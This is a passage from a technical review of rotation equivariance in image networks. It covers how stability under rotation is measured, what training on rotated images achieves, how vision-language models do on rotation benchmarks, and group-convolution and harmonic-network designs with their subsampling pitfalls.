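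*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) presents a harder case, although only for shifts. Shifman and Weiss moved the frame of a photograph by one pixel, so that it lost a column or row on one side and gained a new one on the other. The table gives the percentage of images for which no such shift changed the result. The last column uses a stricter test than keeping the same class label. An image passes if the photograph with the most similar network features, out of about 1,300 in the same class, stays the same.

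| Model | Accuracy | Same class | Same most similar photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | 84.1 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.9 | 97.3 | 89.8 |

The two accurate standard models are more stable than ResNet-50, which agrees with the 410-model study. However, the alias-free network is the least accurate of the four and by far the most stable. Michaeli and Soudry's transformer also became much more stable without becoming more accurate. So accuracy and equivariance tend to rise together when researchers improve models in the usual ways, but either can change without the other.

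### An apparent conflict over architecture and size

Studies of individual layers seem to contradict Gruver and colleagues. Bruintjes and colleagues found more rotation equivariance in the middle layers of convolutional networks than in those of a vision transformer or an MLP-Mixer. They also found little correlation between a model's accuracy and its rotation equivariance before the final pooling, although they compared only six models.

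The difference between outputs and features probably explains most of this. LEE for a classifier counts a change in a middle layer only if it affects the final probabilities, while unit matching counts every change in the layer, including those that later layers cancel, such as the change to (−4, 3), which leaves the gradient magnitude the same. A transformer can therefore have irregular features but a stable output. In Bruintjes and colleagues' own results, the transformer was among the most equivariant models at the final stage.

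The size of the rotation does not fully explain the differences between these studies' results. Deng and colleagues used quarter turns, as Bruintjes and colleagues did, but measured the output and found the link with accuracy. Lin and colleagues measured features under turns of at most 15° and found large differences between architectures. In an MLP-Mixer, for example, the equivariance score rose with depth from 0.36 to about 0.60, whereas in ResNet-101 it fell.

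Angle could still account for part of the disagreement. LEE detects aliasing from nonlinearities, which quarter turns can't reveal. Photographs are also often slightly tilted but rarely rotated by a quarter turn, so training may teach a network to tolerate only the slight tilts.

The disagreement over size extends beyond rotation. Bruintjes and colleagues trained four versions of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with one, two, four and eight times the base number of units per layer, and tested them with shifts. The middle layers were more equivariant in the narrower versions, but all four versions were about equally invariant at the end of the network. Chance matches between units can't explain the difference in the middle layers, because they would make the wider versions look more equivariant.

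Gruver and colleagues also used shifts to compare models of different sizes, but they measured the outputs of much larger models trained on ImageNet. A wide network trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs may have spare capacity for irregular features, while a large ImageNet model may need its capacity for accuracy. Neither study tested rotation while varying only model size. Measuring the outputs and middle layers of the same models, at several widths and at angles from 1° to 90°, would separate these explanations.

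## Testing whether a model's answers survive rotation

A tester can check a model's answers directly by rotating a set of images, running the whole model on every copy and comparing the results. This check is useful because a low rate of change at the start of a rotation doesn't guarantee the right answer after 20° or 180°. The tester doesn't need access to the model's layers, so the method also works for commercial models that return only text.

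### Four ways to compare answers

The simplest test is to measure accuracy at each angle, which is the share of images the model labels correctly at 0°, at 90° and so on. The results are best reported separately for each angle, because a model can have a high average accuracy and still do badly at one angle. The table shows three invented models, each tested on the same 100 images.

| Model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average | Right at all four angles |
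|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 96 | 97 | 53 | 86 | 53 |
| B | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| C | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 44 |

All three models average 86%, but model A gets almost half the images wrong at 270°. Models B and C are both 86% accurate at every angle. B fails on the same 14 images each time, while C fails on a different 14 at each angle, so it gets 56 images wrong at least once.

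The second test is agreement, the share of images that receive the same label before and after a rotation. Deng and colleagues used it to compare ImageNet classifiers. It doesn't require correct labels, so a tester can use any photographs, but a model that gives every image the same label gets a perfect score. A drop in accuracy limits how high agreement can be. Model A labels 98 images correctly when they are upright and 53 when they are rotated by 270°, so at least 45 labels must have changed.

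A label can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. The third test therefore compares probabilities. For each image x, Kvinge and colleagues average the model's class probabilities over all the rotated copies and measure how far each copy's probabilities are from that average. If p_k(gx) is the probability of class k after rotation g, p̄_k(x) is its average over the orbit and |G| is the number of rotations, then

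divergence = (1/|G|) Σ_g Σ_k p_k(gx) · ln( p_k(gx) / p̄_k(x) ).

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are identical. Suppose a model gives "ship" a probability of 0.9 at three angles and 0.6 at the fourth, with "not a ship" as the only other class. The average probability of "ship" is 0.825. The divergence from the average prediction is 0.02 for each of the first three copies and 0.14 for the last, so the mean divergence is about 0.05, although the label never changed. With four copies, the largest possible value is ln 4, or 1.39, which occurs when the model is certain of a different class at every angle.

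The fourth test counts an image as correct only if the model is right at every angle tried, as in the last column of the table. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared three ways of finding a combination of rotation and shift that makes a classifier fail. The rotations were up to 30° either way, and the shifts were up to about a tenth of the image's width. A ResNet-50 classified 76% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63% when they followed the gradient of the network's error towards a worse combination, to 48% when they tried ten random combinations, and to 31% when they tried all 775 combinations on a grid.

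The gradient method did badly because the error rises and falls many times as the image turns, so the search stops at the first small peak. The failing angles don't form one continuous range, so an image might pass at 10° and 14° but fail at 12°. A finer grid can only lower the worst-angle score, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how many angles were tested.

When the photographs were only rotated, at 31 angles spaced 2° apart, the ResNet-50 classified 45% of them correctly at every angle. Lost corners don't explain the drop. Engstrom and colleagues also trained and tested a network on photographs with a black border wide enough to keep every corner, and it classified 24% of them correctly at every angle.

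### What training on rotated images secures

The usual remedy is data augmentation, which randomly alters each image every time it is used in training. Engstrom and colleagues compared three kinds of training. The first was standard training, which includes random crops. The second added random rotations of up to 30° and small shifts. The third tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image and trained on the one that gave the largest error, which took about six times as long. The figures are the percentages of images classified correctly when rotation was the only change at test time.

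| Images and training | Upright | Random angle | Every one of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93 | 75 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random turns | 90 | 91 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest of ten | 91 | 92 | 82 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76 | 68 | 45 |
| ImageNet, random turns | 66 | 69 | 47 |
| ImageNet, hardest of ten | 76 | 74 | 61 |

Training with random rotations tripled the worst-angle score on CIFAR-10's small photographs. On ImageNet, it raised that score by two points but lowered the score on upright photographs by ten. The ImageNet network did slightly better on randomly rotated photographs than on upright ones, perhaps because it had rarely seen an upright one in training. Training on the hardest of ten random rotations of each photograph worked much better, but the network still classified about one photograph in seven correctly when upright and incorrectly at some other angle.

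Engstrom and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. They ran the network on several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input and took the most common answer. For the standard ImageNet network, this raised worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts from 31% to 40% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76% to 73%. For a standard network trained on handwritten digits, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26% to 19%.

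Without rotated training images, a network may become less tolerant of rotation as it learns. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), measured this in the second-last layer of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Their score compares d, the cosine distance between the features of an image and its rotated copy, with b, the distance between the features of an image and a rotated copy of some other image:

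invariance = (b − d) / b.

If unrelated images are 0.8 apart in the network's representation and rotated copies are 0.2 from their originals, the score is 0.75. A score of zero means that rotated copies are as far from their originals as unrelated images are from each other.

Training on ImageNet raised the score for shifts and colour changes but lowered it for rotation. Neither the standard augmentations (random crops and mirror flips) nor the choice of architecture made much difference, except for shifts. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the variation in the data itself. Photographs of one class often differ in lighting and in the object's position, but the object is seldom rotated by a large angle.

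This seems to contradict Kvinge and colleagues, who found that training made features more invariant relative to the distance between images, but they had trained their networks on digits at random angles. They also trained classifiers to recognise ships in overhead images. Classifiers that started from random weights became slightly less invariant during training, while those that started from ImageNet weights became slightly more invariant but remained less invariant than the first group.

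Kvinge and colleagues also studied how a network trained on rotated digits becomes invariant, comparing it with one built to be equivariant to 45° turns. Both classified over 98% of digits correctly. In the ordinary network, the match between turned images and turned feature maps hardly improved after the start of training, while the last layers became steadily more invariant. Measuring this match, like using SEIS, would miss rotated families, but the results suggest that augmentation acts mostly near the output.

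Some of the learned invariance carried over to images unlike the training digits. On these, the ordinary network's features were only a little less invariant than the equivariant network's, though its output probabilities were less stable.

### Rare classes

Augmentation rotates every class equally. Real datasets may contain thousands of examples of one class at all angles and only a handful of another. Ideally, a network would learn from the common class that angle doesn't matter and apply this to the rare one. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. They then rotated each remaining image once, by a random angle, and kept it at that angle. Augmentation would instead have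 shown the network the same five images from the smallest class at hundreds of angles.

Invariance was measured by rotating new test images and calculating the KL divergence between the network's output probabilities before and after. The smaller the class, the more the network's answers changed under rotation. The pattern held in 30 versions of the dataset, each with a different ranking of the classes by size, so it doesn't depend on which characters were rare.

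Small classes have fewer characters as well as fewer angles. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters, so that large classes differed only in having more rotated versions of them. The trend remained, so the variety of angles accounts for most of it. Showing rare classes more often late in training helped somewhat, but repeating the same few images adds no new angles.

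Rare classes barely affect overall accuracy, so an overall score hides this problem, just as an average over angles hides poor accuracy at one angle. A tester should report accuracy for each class at each angle.

### Missing angles and a theory of why networks fail on them

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ran a cleaner version of the test. They rotated handwritten digits to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all the images except the upright copies of one digit, such as 5. A network that had learned that rotating a digit never changes which digit it is would recognise an upright 5.

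A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing copies than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Adding more angles improved the networks' accuracy until they classified the missing copies correctly.

Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of very wide networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, training a network becomes equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts an image's label from its similarity to each training image. The kernel here is the function that computes these similarities, not a convolution filter. The network's architecture determines this function.

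Take one image from each of two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and rotate each to N evenly spaced angles. Arrange the 2N copies in a ring so that the classes alternate, and suppose that the similarity between two copies depends only on how many steps apart they are. The table of similarities then breaks up into waves around the ring, each with its own strength λ (an eigenvalue of the table). If one copy is missing from the training data, the prediction for it misses the true label by

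error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all 2N waves),

where λ_N is the strength of the fastest wave, which changes sign at every step, as the labels do. An error below 1 leaves the prediction on the correct side of zero. An error above 1 puts it on the wrong side.

With N = 2, each class has an upright copy and an upside-down copy. Each copy has similarity 1 to itself, s to the other copy of its class, and d to copies of a different class. The four strengths are 1 + s + 2d, 1 − s (twice) and 1 + s − 2d, the last being that of the fastest wave.

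| Similarities | Strengths | Error | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.6, d = 0.2 | 2.0, 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 | 0.83/1.58 = 0.53 | Right |
| s = 0.2, d = 0.4 | 2.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 2.50/1.38 = 1.82 | Wrong |

In the second row, the upside-down copy resembles the other class more than it resembles its own upright version. The network was trained on the other class at both angles, but this doesn't help because it can only compare the missing copy with the training images, and the most similar ones have the wrong label.

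The error falls when the classes are farther apart. It also falls when the angles are more closely spaced, because a digit turned by 10° looks more like the original than one turned by 45°. The improvement is gradual in both the theory and the experiments, with no point at which the network suddenly learns the rule. This fits the results for rare Japanese characters, where having few images also means wide gaps between angles.

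The theory relies on approximations. Real digits don't form an even ring, so Perin and Deny average the similarities to make the ring even. The formula still tracked the errors of most of the infinitely wide networks they tested, and its predictions roughly matched the accuracy of an ordinary trained network as the number of angles grew.

It fitted less well for a convolutional network that averages each feature map over all positions before producing its output. This network's errors on the missing copies were low but not zero. Perin and Deny suspect that rotated copies of a digit contain similar small patterns, which such a network can match wherever they appear. When they used filters that didn't overlap, the network failed on some pairs of digits.

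### Recognising a rotated copy

Vision-language models answer questions about images. An encoder, usually a vision transformer, converts each image into lists of numbers, which a language model uses to write the answer. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer et al., 2026) introduces SERGE, a benchmark that tests whether these models can tell that one image is a rotated copy of another. Each test shows an upright image and a rotated copy of either that image or a different one. The model has to say whether rotating the first image could produce the second.

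The images include photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object, as well as English letters and handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection covering 50 scripts. The table gives the percentage of true rotated pairs that two of the models recognised.

| Images | Angles | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180°, 270° | 99 | 85 |
| Photographs | 10° to 90° | 98 | 89 |
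| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180°, 270° | 85 | 73 |
| Printed English letters | 10° to 90° | 53 | 79 |
| Handwritten English letters | 10° to 90° | 39 | 37 |
| Omniglot characters | 10° to 90° | 70 | 55 |

These were the strongest of the six main models in the study, and the figures do not apply to their successors. The four open models, from the Qwen family, recognised between 2% and 14% of the Omniglot pairs. Nine people who took a 60-pair version of the character test made no mistakes and averaged less than three seconds per pair.

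When asked instead to name the object from the seven kinds, all six models scored 100% on photographs and at least 94% on sketches. Qiu and colleagues take the contrast to mean that the models recognise familiar things but have little grasp of geometry. But the naming question came with the same pair of images, so a model could answer from the upright one alone. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that these models can name rotated objects.

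Familiarity explains only part of the pattern. Both models in the table did worse on handwritten English letters than on Omniglot, which includes scripts that few people can read, and GPT-5.2 did worse on printed English letters too. Models may do better on photographs because colours and textures identify a turned copy without any comparison of shapes, whereas a character can be identified only by its shape.

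Some models also had a bias against answering yes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised 6% of rotated printed letters when asked the original question and 81% when it had to choose between two written descriptions of the pair. It never mistook different letters for rotated copies in the second version, so the original wording caused most of the failure on printed letters. On Omniglot, the same change raised recognition from 13% to 89%, but the model then also accepted 61% of the pairs that showed different characters, so the new wording mainly replaced missed matches with false ones.

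GPT-5.2 improved a great deal after seeing two labelled example pairs. On Malayalam characters it went from 34% to 85%, with hardly any more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't benefit from the examples, and changing the wording made little difference, so its failures on characters look more like a real weakness in comparing shapes.

### Whether the encoder is invariant

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the encoder preserves invariance and that the language model fails to use it. Their first piece of evidence is that the cosine similarity between an encoder's features for an image and for its rotated copy stays high for rotations of up to 30° and then falls, most steeply in the DINOv2 encoder. Their second comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the concatenated features of both images and predicts which of nine angles, from 10° to 90°, separates them. Random guessing would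 be right 11% of the time. The probe's accuracy on scripts absent from its training data was as follows:

| Encoder | All angles | At 40° | At 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 78% | 57% | 100% |
| CLIP | 83% | 70% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own | 83% | 68% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 93% | 83% | 100% |

These two results can both be true. Suppose an encoder represents a character rotated by θ as (10, cos θ, sin θ). At 0° this is (10, 1, 0), and at 90° it is (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between these vectors is 100/101, or about 0.99, because the large first number dominates. A probe can still recover the angle from the other two numbers alone.

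But the probe's success contradicts the claim of invariance. An exactly invariant encoder would give the same features for both images in a pair, whatever the angle between them. The joined lists for 10° and 90° would then be identical, and the probe could do no better than 11%. The encoders are better described as sensitive to rotation, since a linear classifier can predict the angle from their features. The probe predicted the angle most accurately for DINOv2, whose similarity also fell the most.

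High similarity would be weak evidence of invariance even without the probe, because Qiu and colleagues don't compare the similarity with a baseline such as the one in Bouchacourt and colleagues' score. All the characters are black strokes on white, so in the example above, a different character might also share the large first number and reach a similarity of 0.99.

Part of the probe's accuracy may come from traces of the rotation process. A 90° turn needs no interpolation, and the probe was almost perfect at that angle and weakest at 40° and 50°. Testing the probe on the turned image alone, or on images that had all been interpolated by the same amount, would show how much these traces contribute.

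More importantly, every pair in the probe's data was two copies of the same character. The probe shows that the features contain the angle between copies, but not that they can distinguish a turned copy from a different character, which was the models' task. That requires features that still separate the two once the angle is accounted for.

Another experiment does support the idea that the language model is the weaker part. Qiu and colleagues trained the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches with captions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog", none of which mentioned rotation, and left the encoder unchanged. The share of rotated sketch pairs that the model recognised rose from 13% to 82%, with no false alarms. The encoder's output must therefore already have contained the necessary information. That information may not have been geometric, though, because the model had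 learned to name sketches and could have named both images and compared the names. This works whenever the wrong pairs show different kinds of object.

### Telling a turned image from a mirrored one

A model can't use most of these shortcuts to tell a mirror image from a rotated copy, because a mirror image has the same name, colours and textures as the original. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, gave this task to four families of vision transformer. In the tests of rotation in the image plane, each pair showed a string of three to six characters and a rotated copy, and half the copies were also mirrored. The strings were English words, random letters or invented symbols.

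Mason and colleagues averaged each layer's features over all the patches of an image, did the same for a copy of it, and trained a small network to judge from the two averages whether the copy was mirrored. The network could do this using some layers from each of the four model families, but only CLIP and DINOv3 still had the information in their last layers. Google's original vision transformer, which was trained on class labels alone, did poorly compared with the others. Training on class labels rewards a network for treating a word and its turned copy alike, and doesn't reward it for keeping the direction.

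The other tasks rotated objects in depth, using block figures like those in a 1971 experiment on mental rotation, and scenes of fruit on a table. Accuracy was usually highest in the middle layers and fell as the rotations became larger. When the block figures could rotate freely, only the largest DINOv3 model had a layer that did better than guessing. In the middle layers of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the features of a block figure making a full turn traced a smooth loop. This loop is a sign of equivariance, because an invariant layer would have kept the features at one point.

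Mason and colleagues trained their classifier for the task, so their results show what information the layers contain, not how a model would answer when asked. Its accuracy was much lower when they used each transformer's summary vector instead of the average over patches. Qiu and colleagues used that summary vector for CLIP and DINOv2, so their measurements may understate what those encoders' patch features contain.

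### Naming the angle

Another test is to ask a model directly which way up an image is. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models one photograph at a time, turned counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and asked them to choose the angle. They had removed photographs that look much the same at every angle, such as a table seen from above. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 50 photographs that people also judged, where guessing would give 25%.

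| Who answered | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

The 2024 and 2025 models in this table could identify upright photographs, and all but the smallest could usually identify upside-down ones. They had difficulty distinguishing the two sideways positions. When GPT-4o had to choose only between a clockwise and a counter-clockwise quarter turn, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 photographs turned counter-clockwise and 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so its answers carried almost no information about the direction.

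Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs, but this didn't solve the problem. The model's accuracy on upside-down images rose to about 80%, while its accuracy on sideways images went up and down, rising for one direction whenever it fell for the other.

Voting over rotated copies worked better. The program rotates the input by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asks the model how far each copy is rotated, subtracts the added rotation from each answer (modulo 360°) and takes the most common result. Suppose a photograph is rotated by 270°, and the model recognises upright and upside-down images but labels every sideways image 90°. The model gets the original wrong, but the other three copies each give 270° after subtraction, so the vote is correct.

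| Extra turn | Copy's true angle | Model's answer | Answer minus extra turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

Three of the four votes are right, although the model got the original photograph wrong. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270° from 21% to 86%, and the model scored at least 80% at every angle. Voting also makes accuracy more even across angles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had ranged from 3% to 95%, scored between 52% and 56% at all four angles. The method requires running the model four times per photograph, and more if the possible angles are closer together.

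## Building rotation symmetry into the architecture and checking that it holds

Voting over rotated copies of an image makes a trained model's answers more consistent, but the model has to run once for every angle. Designers can instead build rotation symmetry into the network, so that its weights exactly follow the rule that ordinary trained networks follow approximately. Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced the standard method, group convolution, in 2016.

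### Group convolution with four rotations

A group convolution learns one filter and applies four copies of it, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so each learned filter produces four maps. For example, a 2 × 2 filter with 1s in its left column and −1s in its right column responds to light on the left. Turning it clockwise in 90° steps gives copies that respond to light at the top, on the right and at the bottom.

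We apply them to a 3 × 3 image that is black (0) except for two white pixels (1), one in the top-left corner and one just below it. A clockwise quarter turn moves the white pixels to the middle and right of the top row. The table gives the four 2 × 2 maps after ReLU, with a slash between each map's rows.

| Copy of the filter | Upright image | Image turned clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Light on the left | 2, 0 / 1, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 0 |
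| Light at the top | 0, 0 / 1, 0 | 1, 2 / 0, 0 |
| Light on the right | 0, 0 / 0, 0 | 1, 0 / 0, 0 |
| Light at the bottom | 0, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 0 |

Each map has turned clockwise and moved to the next copy. A unit in the next layer has one grid of weights for each of the four maps, and its own copies have to follow both changes. Number the copies 0 to 3 and let w_g be the unit's grid for input copy g. The unit's copy h then applies to input copy g the grid

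W_{h,g} = w_{g−h}, turned by h quarter turns,

where g − h wraps around from 0 to 3.

Suppose the unit detects the lower end of the white bar. It has a weight of 1 at the top left of the "light on the left" map and another at the bottom left of the "light at the top" map, so it gives 2 + 1 = 3 on the upright image. Its clockwise copy has these weights at the top right of the "light at the top" map and the top left of the "light on the right" map, so it also gives 2 + 1 = 3 on the turned image. The four copies respond (3, 0, 0, 0) before the turn and (0, 3, 0, 0) after it, so their maximum is 3 both times. If a programmer turned the weight grids but forgot to move each one to the next map, the clockwise copy would give only 1.

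A group convolution has a quarter as many free weights as an ordinary layer with the same number of maps, but does the same amount of arithmetic. Edixhoven and colleagues halved the number of learned filters, which kept the number of weights about equal to that of an ordinary network. Their network has twice as many maps as the ordinary one and does roughly four times as much arithmetic. These increases may account for some of the accuracy such networks gain on upright photographs.

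### Covering every angle with circular harmonics

Worrall and colleagues designed their Harmonic Networks for rotations of any size. At distance r and position angle α from its centre, each filter has the weight

W(r, α) = R(r) · e^{i(mα + β)}.

Training sets the profile R and the starting angle β, while the whole number m, called the order, is fixed. The response is a complex number, so it has a length and a direction. When the image turns by φ about the filter's centre, the length stays the same and the direction turns by mφ. An order of 0 gives an invariant response, and the two gradient filters together have order 1.

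Applying an ordinary ReLU to each component of the arrows would break equivariance, so the network applies ReLU to their lengths and keeps their directions. For example, if it subtracts 2 from every length before the ReLU, the response (3, 4), with length 5, becomes (1.8, 2.4). When the image is turned by 30°, the response is (0.60, 4.96), which becomes (0.36, 2.98). This is (1.8, 2.4) turned by 30°, as equivariance requires.

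Orders add from layer to layer, so a filter of order −1 applied to a map of order 1 gives an invariant result. The filter turns an arrow with direction θ at position angle α into one with direction θ − α + β. The result depends on the angles only through the difference θ − α, as in the circle detector, but here θ is the direction of the gradient instead of the edge. Changing β changes which difference the unit responds to most strongly. The network sums only maps of the same order, because the sum of arrows that turn at different speeds would be unpredictable.

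Worrall and colleagues used maps of orders 0 and 1 in most of their experiments. Arithmetic with complex numbers takes more computation than with real numbers, so a harmonic network with these two orders and 16 maps per layer needs as much computation as an ordinary network with 64. More general steerable networks, such as the E(2)-CNNs, allow many orders and connect every input order to every output order, so their computation grows with the number of input orders times the number of output orders.

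### Where the guarantee ends

A design with four rotations does not guarantee invariance to a 45° turn. With cosine tuning, the four detectors' responses to an edge at one detector's preferred angle are (1, 0, 0, 0), and turning the edge 45° changes them to (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). The second list is not a reordering of the first, so the pooled response ripples with angle, as it does for any small set of detectors. Using eight or sixteen rotations reduces the ripple but requires interpolation to estimate the turned filters' weights.

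Harmonic networks handle all rotation angles exactly only for continuous images. Worrall and colleagues found that on a pixel grid, the magnitude of the response stayed nearly constant as the input rotated, with small regular fluctuations. They avoided max pooling because it would make the point about which a layer is equivariant depend on the image.

Subsampling can break even the guarantee for quarter turns. For example, max pooling the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 gives 2, 4 and leaves out the 9. A half turn reverses the row to 9, 4, 3, 2, 1, and pooling then gives 9, 3 and leaves out the 1. An equivariant layer would have given 4, 2.

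For width i, window k and stride s, the windows leave (i − k) mod s values unused at the far end. A turn brings different values to that end, so exact equivariance requires

(i − k) mod s = 0.

In the example, (5 − 2) mod 2 is 1. A window of 3 meets the condition and gives 3, 9 for the original row and 9, 3 for the reversed one.

Edixhoven and colleagues propose fixing this by choosing an input width that satisfies the condition at every layer, which requires no change to the architecture. Many networks halve the width five times, using filters of odd width and a stride of 2, so each of these layers needs an odd input width. An image width of 225 works because the five layers receive widths of 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15. With the usual ImageNet width of 224, they receive 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14, which are all even.

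*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changes the subsampling instead. Its layer rotates each copy's map upright, subsamples it and rotates the result back to the copy's orientation. The reversed row 9, 4, 3, 2, 1 is in the copy for a half turn, so the layer reverses it to 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, pools to get 2, 4 and reverses that to 4, 2. The 9 is left out for both the original row and the reversed one.

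### How networks exploit the break

Edixhoven and colleagues trained ordinary networks, group-convolution networks whose subsampling broke the condition, and group-convolution networks that met it. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first on the original test images and then averaged over the four quarter-turn positions.

| Images | Ordinary | Four rotations, condition broken | Four rotations, condition met |
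|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.0, 48.1 | 72.5, 60.0 | 72.6, 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1, 38.6 | 75.0, 58.8 | 72.3, 72.3 |
| Tissue (PatchCamelyon) | 85.4, 82.4 | 87.5, 86.7 | 87.4, 87.4 |

The exact networks necessarily score the same in both tests. On ImageNet, the average for the network with broken subsampling includes its 72.5% on upright photographs, so it gets only about 56% of the turned ones right. On CIFAR-100 it beats the exact network by 2.7 points on upright images, presumably because the broken symmetry lets it use the fact that photographs are normally upright.

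The designer knows the operation g′ for every layer, so a tester can look for the fault directly. The tester rotates the input, runs the network and compares each layer's maps with the rotated and reordered maps from the original input. For quarter turns, any difference larger than rounding error indicates a fault at or before that layer. In the tissue network, the early layers had a stride of 1 and an error of exactly zero.

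Edixhoven and colleagues found that during training on ImageNet, this error rose sharply in the last stage of the network and ended higher than before training. They conclude that the network learned to be less equivariant. However, the error is not divided by the size of the responses, so larger responses could explain part of the increase. The evidence from tissue images, which have no natural upright position, is unclear because the paper's text describes a gradual fall in the last stage's error, while the plot's caption describes a rise.

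After training on upright digits, the exactly equivariant network classified rotated digits much better than the networks whose equivariance was broken, even at angles between the quarter turns it was designed for. When the training digits covered all angles, the three group-convolution networks, with input widths of 27, 28 and 29 pixels, scored within 0.05 points of one another, although only the 28-pixel network was exactly equivariant.

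### Built-in and learned symmetry on rotated digits

Rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits at random angles, has long been the standard test for these designs. It has 12,000 images for training and validation and 50,000 for testing. Of the first six figures below, the one for the Fourier version comes from *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, and the other five come from Worrall and colleagues' comparison. The last two figures come from a 2022 comparison by Gruver and colleagues.

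| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 5.03% |
| The same, with extra rotated training images | 3.50% |
| Four rotations, pooled after every layer | 3.21% |
| Four rotations, pooled at the end (first group-convolution network) | 2.28% |
| The same, with a Fourier step instead of pooling | 2.00% |
| Harmonic network | 1.69% |
| Fine-tuned masked autoencoder | 1.14% |
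| E(2)-CNN | 0.68% |

Pooling over rotations at the end works better than pooling after every layer, which fits the argument that middle layers should keep the angle. But pooling each filter separately at the end still loses the relative angle between the parts of a pattern. Suppose two filters, each applied at four rotations a quarter turn apart, respond (5, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 0) to one pattern, and (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0) to another. The maximum is 5 for each filter in both cases, although the two parts are at the same angle in the first pattern and a quarter turn apart in the second.

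*Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* replaces the pooling with the magnitudes of a Fourier transform taken across filters and copies together. These magnitudes stay the same when all the filters' responses shift by one copy, and they differ between the two patterns. However, they are the same whether the second part is a quarter turn clockwise or anticlockwise from the first.

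The masked autoencoder is a transformer trained first to fill in hidden parts of photographs and then on the digits. It has no built-in rotation symmetry, yet it beats several networks that have it. It was trained on far more images than those networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the symmetry itself helps. The gap between it and the E(2)-CNN is 230 test images out of 50,000.

In *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal*, Karella, Allen and colleagues (2026) report an error of 0.92% for their new design, against 1.18% for an E(2)-CNN they trained themselves. The published E(2)-CNN error is lower than both, at 0.68%, which suggests that the details of training matter about as much as the choice between these designs.

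Karella and colleagues also trained networks on upright digits and tested them on rotated ones. A small ResNet scored 46.3%, down from 98.6% when it was trained on rotated digits. The E(2)-CNN scored 97.2% and the new design 99.4%. Training data can therefore supply most of the symmetry on this task if it includes rotated digits.

### Transformers and Mamba

Group convolution carries over to vision transformers if every part of the transformer preserves the rotation symmetry. Fu and colleagues embed the patches with four rotated copies of each filter and share weights between copies as in a group convolution. Attention then needs no change, because it compares two patches by multiplying their features and summing the products over all copies, and this sum stays the same when both patches' copies are reordered in the same way. The position encodings must be changed so that patches that a quarter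 turn would swap, such as the four corners, share one encoding.

On ImageNet, adding rotation and mirror symmetry raised the accuracy of a large vision transformer from 77.2% to 80.3% and cut its weights from 87 million to 38 million. But the ordinary version did worse than a transformer a quarter of its size, so part of the gain may come from having fewer weights to overfit. The smallest transformer gained only 0.3 points.

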